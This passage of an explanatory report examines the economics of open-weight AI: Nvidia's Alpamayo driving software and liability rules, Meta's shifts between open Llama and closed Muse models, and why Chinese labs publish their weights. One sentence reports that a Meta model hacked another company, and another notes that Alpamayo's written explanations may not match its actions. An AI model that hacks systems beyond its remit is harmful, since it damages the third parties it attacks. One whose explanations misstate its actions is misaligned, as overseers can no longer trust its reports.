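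Nvidia can profit even if carmakers ignore Alpamayo. Counterpoint Research lists Momenta, Wayve, Nuro, Pony.ai and WeRide among the rival developers whose software runs on Nvidia's car computers. By March 2026 BYD, Geely, Isuzu and Nissan were building cars or buses on Nvidia's Hyperion platform, and TIER IV, the company behind Autoware, was using it for robotaxis. If carmakers come to share a common base, as many phone makers share Android, it may be Nvidia's computer. Free driving software complements that computer, as the free model complemented computing in the worked example.

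### Why a shared driving system is harder to sell

A car gains little value from having many other users, the benefit written v(y) in Katz and Shapiro's model. Carmakers could still save money by sharing development costs, but several things reduce that saving.

A driving model depends on where the car's sensors are. Alpamayo 2 Super's test set-ups use six cameras in fixed positions. If a carmaker moves a camera or adds lidar, which measures distance with laser light, it has to adapt the model and test it again. Phone makers also adapt Android to their hardware, but their mistakes are less likely to injure people.

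Carmakers and robotaxi firms also guard their recordings, which show how their sensors perform on the roads they serve. Bolt and Nvidia must adapt the software to European driving, so Bolt will begin in Madrid in 2027, if regulators allow it, with cars that only collect data. Lambert (2026), in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*, pointed out that Lucid's robotaxis for Uber in the United States use Nuro's software instead. A carmaker can therefore use different driving systems for different customers, which weakens any one system's claim to be the standard.

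### Who answers for the car

A carmaker cannot put downloaded software on the road as easily as a phone maker could install Android. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet federal safety standards, while in the European Union an authority must approve each vehicle type before the maker can sell it. Both systems apply to the finished vehicle, so the carmaker needs evidence for the software it installs, wherever it came from. Nvidia tells developers to test both the components and the whole system with data from their own use case before deploying Alpamayo.

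Companies can charge for safety evidence. Apex.AI, one of the Autoware Foundation's founders, turned the free Robot Operating System into a closed product. In 2021 the German testing firm TÜV Nord certified it to the strictest level of ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics. Nvidia's Halos Safe, developed with TÜV Rheinland and others, links a car's safety evidence to particular simulations and road tests. A carmaker that downloads free software may still have to buy or produce such evidence, so supplying it can give a company control over carmakers, much as the Play Store gave Google control over phone makers.

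Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, requires an "authorised self-driving entity" to answer for how each self-driving vehicle behaves. The EU's new product liability rules cover products sold from 9 December 2026. They exempt free software supplied outside commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a product is liable for defects in that software. Nvidia gives Alpamayo away to support its business, so the exemption may not apply.

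Regulators and carmakers can therefore still act when openly released driving software fails. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and Cruise took its fleet off the road and recalled 950 cars. Cruise's software was closed, but the state could also have suspended the permits if the company had been using downloaded software. Nvidia can't recall downloaded copies of Alpamayo, but a carmaker can recall its cars or update their software remotely.

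This arrangement depends on the quality of the carmaker's tests. If several carmakers distil their systems from one teacher model, they may all inherit the same blind spot. Alpamayo's written explanations could help engineers find such faults, but they may not always match what the model does. Nvidia reported that extra training improved the consistency between explanation and action by 37 per cent. Nordqvist found no independent safety results in the Mercedes-Benz announcement.

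It also depends on there being a manufacturer. In 2016 the US start-up comma.ai cancelled a driver-assistance device after the US regulator asked questions about its safety, and then published the software, openpilot, under the MIT licence. Owners now install openpilot on hundreds of car models, using a small computer that comma.ai sells. Openpilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise, and comma.ai describes it as a research tool whose users must follow local law. Comma.ai has threatened to block altered versions with weakened safety features from its servers, but those versions can still run without the servers. No carmaker has certified the combination of openpilot and the car.

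### Applying this to general-purpose models

The argument that whoever builds a downloaded model into a product will be responsible for it holds for some uses of language models. A company that builds an open-weight model into a medical device must satisfy the medical regulator, just as it would with a closed model. It can test the device for a defined purpose, much as a developer can test a Level 4 car for the defined area where it drives.

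A general-purpose model has no such limits once its developer publishes it. People can use it to summarise contracts or to write malicious code without anyone's approval. Someone who intends harm will not seek certification, and may never put a product on the market that a regulator could recall. Product liability helps little because it deals mainly with defects, and a model that gives competent help to a criminal may be working as designed.

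Driving models are easier to control because a car on a public road is visible, must be registered, and has an owner the police can find. But their weights can also be used in machines that vehicle rules don't cover. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia (2026) published a guide to using Alpamayo for robot navigation, and a robot in a warehouse or on a private site does not need the approval that a carmaker must get.

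## Meta: open, closed, and partly open again

Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising on Facebook, Instagram and its other apps, so it could afford to give software away, as Google did with Android. Meta published the weights of its best models until 2025, then released a flagship model without its weights. Since August 2026 it has published weights again, but not those of its strongest models.

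### Why Meta gave Llama away

Meta announced the first Llama models on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It sent them only to researchers who applied, and barred commercial use. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and after that anyone could get them. Within weeks a programmer had written llama.cpp, which ran the smallest model on a laptop, and a Stanford group had spent less than $600 fine-tuning that model to follow instructions.

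Meta let companies use Llama 2 commercially from July 2023. A year later it published Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights and came close to the best closed models of the time.

Zuckerberg explained the policy to investors on an earnings call on 1 February 2024. He said that openness helped Meta recruit, that open software often becomes an industry standard, and that when other companies build on Meta's technology it becomes "easier to integrate new innovations into our products". Meta's own assistant ran on Llama, so when outsiders wrote a faster program or found a better training method for Llama, Meta's engineers could use it with little conversion. In June 2023, for example, a hobbyist known as kaiokendev increased the amount of text Llama could handle at once from about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 8,000. Meta's researchers were about to publish nearly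 the same method.

Zuckerberg gave more reasons in an essay in July 2024. Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and he did not want to depend on a rival's closed AI in the same way. He expected competition to be so fast that publishing any one model would give away little. Selling access to models was also not Meta's business. He also wrote that openness would keep power from concentrating in a few companies, in a passage that Fortune (2025) later quoted.

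Meta is more like the buyer in the earlier worked example than the computing seller, though both gain when the model becomes free. Meta could have protected itself from a monopolist by training a model and keeping it private, so Zuckerberg's case for publishing rests mainly on outside improvements, recruiting and the damage to rivals who charge for their models. He told investors in 2024 that Meta was not acting out of altruism.

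Zuckerberg also defended open models on safety grounds in the essay. He wrote that outsiders could inspect them and find their faults, and that hostile states could steal closed models anyway.

### The Llama licence

Any company with more than 700 million monthly users in the month before Meta released a Llama version had to ask Meta for a licence, which Meta could refuse. A start-up that passed 700 million users after the release could keep using that version. The clause therefore restricted only a handful of companies that were already very large, including Google and Apple. Zuckerberg also told investors in July 2023 that cloud companies reselling Llama should pay Meta part of the revenue.

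A separate use policy banned weapons work, military use, crime and much else. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool from a Llama model. Meta said it had not authorised the use, but it could not take the weights back. The same month Meta exempted US government agencies and their contractors from the military ban.

Llama 2's licence also barred people from using its outputs to improve other language models. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 and instead required anyone distributing a model trained on Llama or its outputs to start the model's name with "Llama" and display "Built with Llama". The rule helps Meta promote Llama as a standard, because every derivative advertises the original. DeepSeek nevertheless put "Llama" near the end of the name DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B.

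The Open Source Initiative said in July 2023 that Llama 2 was not open source, although Meta called it that. Under the group's definition, a licence cannot discriminate against persons or groups, as the user cap does, or against fields of use, as the use policy does. Meta also published too little about its training data to meet the group's later standard for AI. Meta responded to such criticism by saying that older definitions of open source did not fit AI models.

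### What the label is worth in Europe

The term has legal value under the EU's AI Act. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the models. Developers who publish the weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt, though they must still respect copyright law and summarise their training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*), which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

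Training a model takes roughly six calculations per weight for each token of training text. By that estimate, the largest Llama 3.1 took 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion calculations, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵, so the exemption would not have covered it under any licence. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also exclude licences that cap the number of users or require a separate commercial licence, so Meta's terms for the smaller Llamas don't qualify.

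Meta avoided part of the problem by withholding the Llama 3.2 models that handle images, and all of Llama 4, from people and companies based in the EU. It had complained that European regulation was unpredictable.

### The retreat

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 in two sizes, Scout and Maverick. It also described a far larger model, Behemoth, which it never published. Meta entered a version of Maverick tuned for conversation on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous answers they prefer, and it ranked second. The published version ranked around thirtieth when the site tested it.

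In June Meta paid about $14 billion for nearly half of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In his letter *Personal Superintelligence* of 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". That day he told investors that his thinking had not changed much, since Meta had never published everything. But he added that some models were becoming too big for most people to run, and that sharing them might mainly help competitors.

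Meta released the new group's first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model on 8 April 2026. Outside Meta's own apps, only selected partners could use it, through a private API. Fortune (2026) judged this more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, which any customer can buy. According to *Life After Llama*, Muse Spark leads on some health and multimodal tests but falls short in coding and agentic work, where a model carries out a task over many steps. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the launch a clean break from Llama and reported Zuckerberg's promise that the Muse family would include new open models.

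### Partly open again

Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August 2026, again keeping its weights closed. On 10 August it promised to publish them and released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model for laptops. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) explains that Meta distilled it from Muse and licensed it under Apache 2.0, so it has no user cap, naming rule or use policy. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed the license as an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old".

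Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future Is for Everyone*, the same day. He called the concentration of AI in a few hands the technology's biggest risk (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). The same article notes that a Meta model had hacked another company days earlier. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reads the essay as an attempt to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had asked the US government for help against large-scale distillation of their models.

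Ars Technica reported that the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 would follow in a few weeks, but they took more than nine. In the meantime Meta released two stronger closed models, Muse Spark 1.3 in September and Muse Wonder on 12 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) followed on 15 October. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as the promised Muse Spark 1.2. It has 816 billion weights, uses 42 billion of them for each token, and can take in a million tokens at once.

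The licence is closer to Llama's than to Glimmer's. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) lists its conditions in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. Products must display "Built with Muse", users must accept a use policy, and companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement before they put the model in a product. The terms also apply to the model's outputs and derivatives, so it is unclear whether developers can safely train other models on text it generates. The licence allows internal research and applications.

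The revenue limit covers many more companies than Llama's user cap. A firm with $240 million in annual sales is mid-sized, and cloud hosts easily exceed that. Lambert says other publishers of open models use similar limits to get a share of what hosts earn. He also expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations.

| Date | Model | Who could get the weights | Main terms |
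|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Llama | approved researchers, then anyone after a leak | no commercial use |
| Jul 2023 | Llama 2 | anyone | user cap, use policy, no training of rival models on outputs |
| Jul 2024 | Llama 3.1 | anyone | user cap, use policy, naming rule |
| Apr 2025 | Llama 4 | anyone based outside the EU | as Llama 3.1 |
| Apr 2026 | Muse Spark | nobody | private API for selected partners |
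| Aug 2026 | Muse Glimmer | anyone | Apache 2.0 |
| Sep and Oct 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3, Muse Wonder | nobody | Meta's own services |
| Oct 2026 | Muse Spark Open | anyone | revenue limit, use policy, display rule |

Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, argues that the AI Act's exemption rewards this split between open and closed models. That is plausible for Glimmer but doubtful for Muse Spark Open, whose revenue limit conflicts with the Commission's guidelines. By the same rule of thumb, it would also cross the systemic-risk threshold if Meta trained it on about 40 trillion tokens, the amount Meta reported for Llama 4 Scout.

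### When openness pays

Economists have built formal models of the decision Meta kept revising. The one by Xu and colleagues has three players and two periods. An incumbent developer sells access to its AI model. A deployer, such as a firm that makes a coding assistant, adapts the AI model for its users and earns money from their use. In the second period, an entrant offers a rival AI model.

In the first period, the incumbent sets a high or low fee per unit of use and a level of openness, η₁. The deployer then chooses how much effort, Q₁, to put into adapting the model, and use grows with that effort. Adapting the model costs cQ₁²/(1 + η₁), where c is a constant, so greater openness lowers the cost.

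If the deployer stays with the incumbent in the second period, its experience divides its costs by 1 + kQ₁, where k is the strength of learning that applies only to the incumbent's model. If it switches, its costs are divided by 1 + η₁, because the incumbent's published tools and settings carry over to the rival's model. Both developers charge the low fee and open fully, so nothing else differs, and the deployer stays only if kQ₁ is at least η₁.

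The incumbent has three possible plans. Under "Harvest", it opens fully, charges the high fee and accepts that the deployer will leave. Under "Defend", it charges the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the deployer. Under "Dominate", it charges the low fee, which increases use and learning, so it can be more open and still keep the deployer.

The table below gives the incumbent's total profit, calculated from the values in one of Xu and colleagues' illustrations. Each unit of use earns the deployer 5, the fees are 2.5 and 0.5, c is 1, and openness can be at most 1.5. Under Harvest, for example, first-period use is (1 + 1.5) × (5 − 2.5) / 2 = 3.125 units, which brings in 7.81 at a fee of 2.5.

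| Learning, k | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 |

As learning gets stronger, the most profitable level of openness falls sharply and then rises again. A developer that becomes less open may therefore have gained an advantage worth protecting.

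A law that forced full openness could backfire. At k = 0.25, the incumbent could no longer keep the deployer, so it would switch from Dominate to Harvest and raise its fee. First-period use would fall from 5.1 to 3.1 units, even though adapting had become easier, while second-period use would rise from 12.9 to 14.1. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early loss outweighs the later gain.

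In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a "generalist" builds a model, a "specialist" improves it for a particular job, and the two share the revenue. The generalist picks an openness level ω between 0 and 1. For each unit of revenue it receives εω + δ(1 − ω), where δ is its share from selling access and ε is the value of the reputation it gains by being open. It also pays a penalty p if ω is below the regulator's threshold for open source.

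A generalist with a strong model tends to close it, because customers will pay without any help from specialists. One with a weaker model may partly open it so that specialists will improve it. A developer that would otherwise stop a little short of the threshold will open up exactly that far, provided that this costs it less than p.

### Testing the models on Meta

Both models describe Meta in 2026 better than in 2024. Meta published Llama 3.1 although it was close to the frontier, which Qiu and colleagues' model predicts only if Meta put a very high value on reputation. In Xu and colleagues' model, the incumbent earns only access fees, which Meta did not charge most Llama users. When both fees are zero, all three plans earn zero. Neither model includes Zuckerberg's main reason for releasing Llama, the benefit to Meta's other products.

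By 2026 Meta was selling access to its models. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* describes a standard price and a much cheaper tier, at $0.10 per million input tokens, for customers who let Meta train on their queries and the answers. The low price and partly open weights loosely resemble Dominate in Xu and colleagues' model, but in that model the deployer learns, while Meta's cheap tier helps Meta learn. Muse Wonder fits Qiu and colleagues' prediction that developers close their strongest models.

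Neither model explains why Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 closed in August and promised five days later to release its weights. Customers' learning and Muse Spark's quality could not have changed that much in five days, so Meta had probably planned the sequence or was responding to events in Washington. Xu and colleagues cite Meta's switch as an example of changing openness, but they warn that differences in quality, complementary products and marketing can produce the same pattern as their three plans.

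### Four other explanations

Llama 4's poor reception explains why Meta rebuilt its AI group and dropped the name, but not why it closed the next model. Lerner and Tirole expect companies that are behind to open up, and Meta was further behind in 2025 than in 2024, so by their reasoning it should have stayed open. But a company that has just failed in public may want to show that a new model works in its own products before letting outsiders examine it closely.

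Cost is a stronger explanation for the closure. Meta's spending on AI had grown greatly, and Zuckerberg's remark about helping competitors suggests that he now saw value in keeping the models private. The revenue limit on Muse Spark Open also fits this explanation. Glimmer fits less well, because Meta asks for nothing in return for it. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, sees the reopening as a way to reach hardware that Meta does not control. Apple, Microsoft and Google own the operating systems on most people's devices, but anyone can install a free model on a laptop.

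Meta's safety rules give a third possible reason. Its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, Meta would stop developing it. If the model would only give an attacker significant help, Meta would keep it internal until safeguards had lowered the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", a dangerous model could still pass the first test if an attacker could do the same with something else.

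Meta says Muse Spark Open met the release thresholds of its current rules, the *Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework*, after extra safety training. Meta did the evaluation itself and released the weights, which it cannot recall, before publishing the full evaluation report. The model card, which Lambert quotes, recommends adding further guardrails for each use. Lambert estimates the extra training lowered the model's score on a general capability index by only about one point.

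Under the policy in Zuckerberg's August essay, Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether the company follows them, according to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*. That takes the decision on those criteria away from Zuckerberg. Outsiders can't yet judge how strict the board will be.

Safety could explain why Meta keeps Wonder closed. AiSeek's news summary *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Wang cited safety when he said Meta generally does not open its most capable models. Safety is a less convincing reason for keeping the first Muse Spark closed, since Meta later published the weights of a newer version. The same summary reports that Zuckerberg had recently called it extremely dangerous for competitors to train more advanced models without releasing them. Meta could answer that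 it does release Wonder as a service, but people who use it that way still depend on the company, and Zuckerberg had named concentration as the biggest risk.

The remaining explanation is Chinese competition. Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Llama as the usual starting point for derivative models, and a July 2026 industry letter had defended open weights. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Zuckerberg criticised American "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs". Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open-weight models that would outrank the best Western one if Muse Spark Open and Beam, a new model from the American start-up Reflection, were excluded. He places Muse Spark Open near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and behind Kimi K3, which came out in July.

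This competition explains the timing of the reopening fairly well. A company gives up little by publishing a model when people can already download better ones, and Meta's release probably adds little danger for the same reason. Meta could withhold Wonder, which had no open equal, and still have the best American open model. But the same competition existed in April, when Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed model, so it cannot fully explain the reopening.

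### What Llama's developers lost

After Meta changed direction, companies that had built on Llama could keep running the weights under the licence they had accepted. Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B, a security model made from Llama 3.1, continued to work.

Between April 2025 and August 2026 Meta released no new Llama and no other general-purpose open model for commercial use, while rival models improved quickly. A firm using Llama that wanted a better model had to choose another family, fine-tune the new model on its old data, rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests. Knowledge of how to work with Llama, which Xu and colleagues' k measures, lost much of its value when the line ended. Developers could still use more general tools such as llama.cpp, which had long supported other companies' models.

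Most Llama users could not realistically switch to Muse Spark. At first only selected partners could use it, and when Meta widened access, customers still had to send their data to Meta's API, which many had chosen Llama to avoid. Meta also would not supply fixes for newly found weaknesses in the old models, so users had to find and repair the faults themselves.

The new open models only partly fill the gap. Glimmer has the freer licence but nearly four times as many weights as the 8-billion-weight Llama that many small projects used. Muse Spark Open is much more capable, but it takes up 816 gigabytes when stored at one byte per weight. Meta's example of a desktop setup that can run it is two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

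## DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi: open weights as a way into world markets

When Meta stopped updating Llama in 2025, many developers who wanted a newer open model switched to a Chinese one. Alibaba's Qwen family passed Llama in total downloads that September. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading open-weight model in 2026 at around $200 million. Alibaba can pay for that with income from online shopping and cloud computing. The start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and MiniMax have no such business, so it is harder to explain why they publish their best models.

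### What R1 changed

DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund called High-Flyer, published R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it came close to the best one OpenAI then sold. Within days DeepSeek's free app was the most downloaded in the United States. On 27 January Nvidia lost more market value than any company had ever lost in a day.

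DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, and Kotasthane and colleagues use this figure to argue that giving models away costs Chinese firms little. But the figure covers only teaching an existing model, DeepSeek-V3, to reason. DeepSeek says V3 cost about $6 million, which leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips.

R1's reception pushed other Chinese companies to release their models more openly. Meinhardt and colleagues compare licences before and after R1. Alibaba had limited two of its Qwen2.5 models to research, but it released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 in April 2025. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but the company published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025.

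DeepSeek has done less than its rivals to make money from its fame. At least 72 Chinese local government agencies had adopted versions of its models by March 2025. Yet *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the company as now partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "open source is more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". DeepSeek's case is therefore weak evidence on whether releasing open weights is profitable.

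### Fame first, customers later

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, argued in March 2024 that a company with a leading model would probably be irrational to publish it. "It's the laggards who might do that instead," Yang said. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and according to the newsletter Interconnected it attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish later ones. By August 2025, after Moonshot had released Kimi K2, Yang was saying open weights help a company find customers it could not reach itself, such as a start-up that trains a legal assistant on top of K2.

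Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, has given similar reasons for releasing its model weights. It wanted to become known first and sell API access later. It also expected many foreign companies to refuse to send their data to a Chinese API, but thought they might run the same model on their own machines or buy access to it from an American host.

Foreign customers matter to Chinese laboratories because the domestic market pays poorly. Graylin and colleagues heard at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that text models earn little in China and that foreign demand drives the laboratories' growth. TMTPost's *免费的代价* describes a domestic price war that cut the price of a million tokens from several yuan to less than one yuan, while foreign customers may pay several times the Chinese price for the same service.

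Zhipu has drawn attention to its models by first releasing them anonymously. On 20 August 2026 a free, unsigned model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account, and became the most-used model there that day. Six days later Zhipu claimed it and published the weights as GLM-5.3-Flash under the MIT licence. In TMTPost's view, Zhipu hid its name so that testers would not mark the model down for being Chinese. Zhipu had introduced GLM-5 the same way in February, and its share price rose more than 38 per cent on the day it revealed that the model was its own. Such publicity can greatly help a start-up that needs to raise money, even if few of the people who download the model ever pay.

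Alibaba's reason for releasing open weights is closer to the worked example about computing. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models raise demand for AI and so for the computing that Alibaba rents out, although a foreign firm that runs Qwen on Amazon's servers pays Alibaba nothing. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34 per cent in the year to the September 2025 quarter. Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of that growth to developers who build on free Qwen models, but the growth rate alone isn't enough evidence, because Alibaba also rents computing to many customers who don't use Qwen.

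Some analysts think the real reason Chinese laboratories release their weights is a shortage of chips. American export controls, they argue, leave the laboratories unable to serve many customers, so they let others do it. Kotasthane and colleagues reject this explanation because Alibaba, which has more computing power than any other Chinese developer, also publishes the most. But Alibaba keeps its strongest models for its own cloud, which weakens their objection. The shortage does seem to affect Moonshot, which had to pause new sign-ups when demand surged after it launched Kimi K3.

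### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026, just before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference opened in Shanghai. Shares in American and South Korean chip makers fell sharply. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that investors feared a repeat of R1.

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and it uses only 16 out of 896 for each token. That makes each answer cheaper to produce, but the computer must still keep all the experts in memory. The published files take up 1.56 terabytes, and an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs at least 20 chips to hold the model. Most people who want to use K3 will therefore pay a company to run it for them.

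Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* ranked the model behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, the strongest closed models on sale at the time, and ahead of the other models in its tests. Moonshot published the weights 11 days later, on 27 July, and was the model's only seller until then.

Moonshot also gave K3 a stricter licence than K2. K2's licence, quoted in Willison (2026), only required very large products to display the model's name. K3's requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if they and their affiliates have taken more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months. Companies can still run K3 for their own purposes without paying. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it.

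Moonshot has signed such agreements with some smaller hosts. In August it was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google. According to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), Moonshot wanted up to 30 per cent of what they earned from K3. They still had to agree on what counted as earnings. If a customer spends $100 on K3 and Moonshot takes 30 per cent of the full amount, it gets $30. If the cloud company may first deduct, say, $60 for chips and electricity, Moonshot gets $12.

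Moonshot charges about $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and several independent hosts charge almost the same, according to 腾讯科技's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. 腾讯科技 found no proof that Moonshot sets the hosts' prices. Still, one would expect hosts with cheaper chips to undercut the rest if they needed only the weights. A fee owed to Moonshot would discourage them from doing so.

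The agreements can include other conditions. Databricks, an American data company that offers Kimi models, forbids its customers from using the models or their outputs to build competing models. American officials could also prohibit such a contract, because it is a transaction.

Moonshot repeated the pattern in the autumn. It launched K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3 with the same number of weights, on 23 October, and the weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for GPT-6 Astra. American officials have accused Moonshot of distilling American models to reach this level of performance.

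### The companies that hold back

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its main Doubao models closed. Its Doubao chatbot is among the most popular in China, and ByteDance can put the models into its own apps and sell them through its own cloud, so it has little need for the recognition that Moonshot and Zhipu sought. It has released the weights of smaller models, including Seed-OSS in August 2025.

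Alibaba publishes many small and medium-sized Qwen models, but since well before K3 it has sold its most advanced ones only through its cloud. Leaders of Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that this was a business decision and that the government had not pressed them to close their own weights. Lin Junyang, who led Qwen's technical work, resigned in March 2026, and press reports linked the departure to a reorganisation and to a dispute over whether to prioritise open releases or revenue. Alibaba said it would keep publishing open models.

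| Company | What it publishes | What it keeps or restricts | Main income |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | its main models | very little | low-priced API; outside funding |
| Alibaba | small and medium Qwen models | its strongest Qwen models | cloud computing |
| Moonshot | K3 and K3.1 Pro, after a delay of 11 days or more | large hosts need an agreement | API, fees from hosts |
| Zhipu | GLM models, with GLM-5.3-Flash under MIT | little | API |
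| MiniMax | M3 and the video model H3 | M3 products earning over $20 million a year need an agreement | API, consumer apps |
| ByteDance | smaller Seed models | Doubao | apps, cloud |

### Whether it pays

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so both now publish accounts. The Zhipu figures come from Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), and most of the MiniMax figures come from Caijing's *MiniMax B 端收入增7倍 公司半年收入达去年全年1.5倍* (2026). The adjusted loss excludes items such as share-based pay.

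| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 million yuan | $117 million |
| Growth in a year | 400% | 283% |
| Share from API and related business services | 86.5% | 63.4% |
| Gross profit as a share of revenue | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | 2,131 million yuan | $297 million |
| Adjusted net loss | 1,964 million yuan | $293 million |
| August revenue at an annual rate | $1.6 billion | $800 million |

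Both companies spent more than twice their revenue on research, and the adjusted losses of both grew. Zhipu's gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan, but its research spending rose by about 540 million.

The August figures are more encouraging. Zhipu calculates its annual rate by multiplying the month's revenue by 12, which implies August revenue of about 900 million yuan, nearly as much as in the whole first half. Six such months at the same gross margin would produce about 1.4 billion yuan in gross profit, or two-thirds of Zhipu's first-half research spending. The same calculation for MiniMax, using the annual rate in Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026), covers only about a quarter of its first-half research spending. Neither calculation accounts for rising research costs or lost customers.

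Moonshot is still private. TMTPost reports that its annualized revenue passed $100 million in March and $300 million in mid-June, before K3, and that more than 70 per cent came from its API.

Zhipu also raised its average API price by about 101 per cent between the start of the year and August, while use of its platform grew more than 40-fold, according to *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026). So free weights have not driven the price of the service to zero. Zhipu's models improved over those months, which explains some of the rise. Running a very large model well is also difficult, and many customers would rather pay someone else to do it.

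Free weights may have hurt another part of the business. Zhipu used to earn most of its money by installing models on customers' own machines, and that revenue fell by a fifth. Customers who can download the model have less reason to pay for installation. But Zhipu was also shifting its effort to the API at the time, and its accounts don't show how much each change contributed to the fall. They also don't show how many of the new API customers first found Zhipu by downloading a model, though the whole strategy depends on downloads bringing in customers.

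### Counting the users

The usual measures of how much people use open models all put Chinese developers ahead, but by very different margins.

| Measure | Chinese share | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| All Hugging Face downloads, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% (US 15.8%) | use after the download; other download sites |
| Downloads of about 1,500 leading language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | the same, and all other kinds of model |
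| New derivative models on Hugging Face, February 2026 | 70% | derivatives that companies keep private |
| Open-model tokens on OpenRouter, January 2026 | 72.7% | closed models; everyone who doesn't use OpenRouter |
| Research papers that use one open-weight family | 60.5% | companies and ordinary users |

The first row comes from a study by researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere, which Meinhardt and colleagues cite. The next three come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which followed the main language models released since ChatGPT. The download share it gives is much higher than the first study's, mainly because the first study also counted the huge number of other models on Hugging Face, such as small programs that sort text or label images. The report's period also runs seven months longer, during which Qwen grew very quickly.

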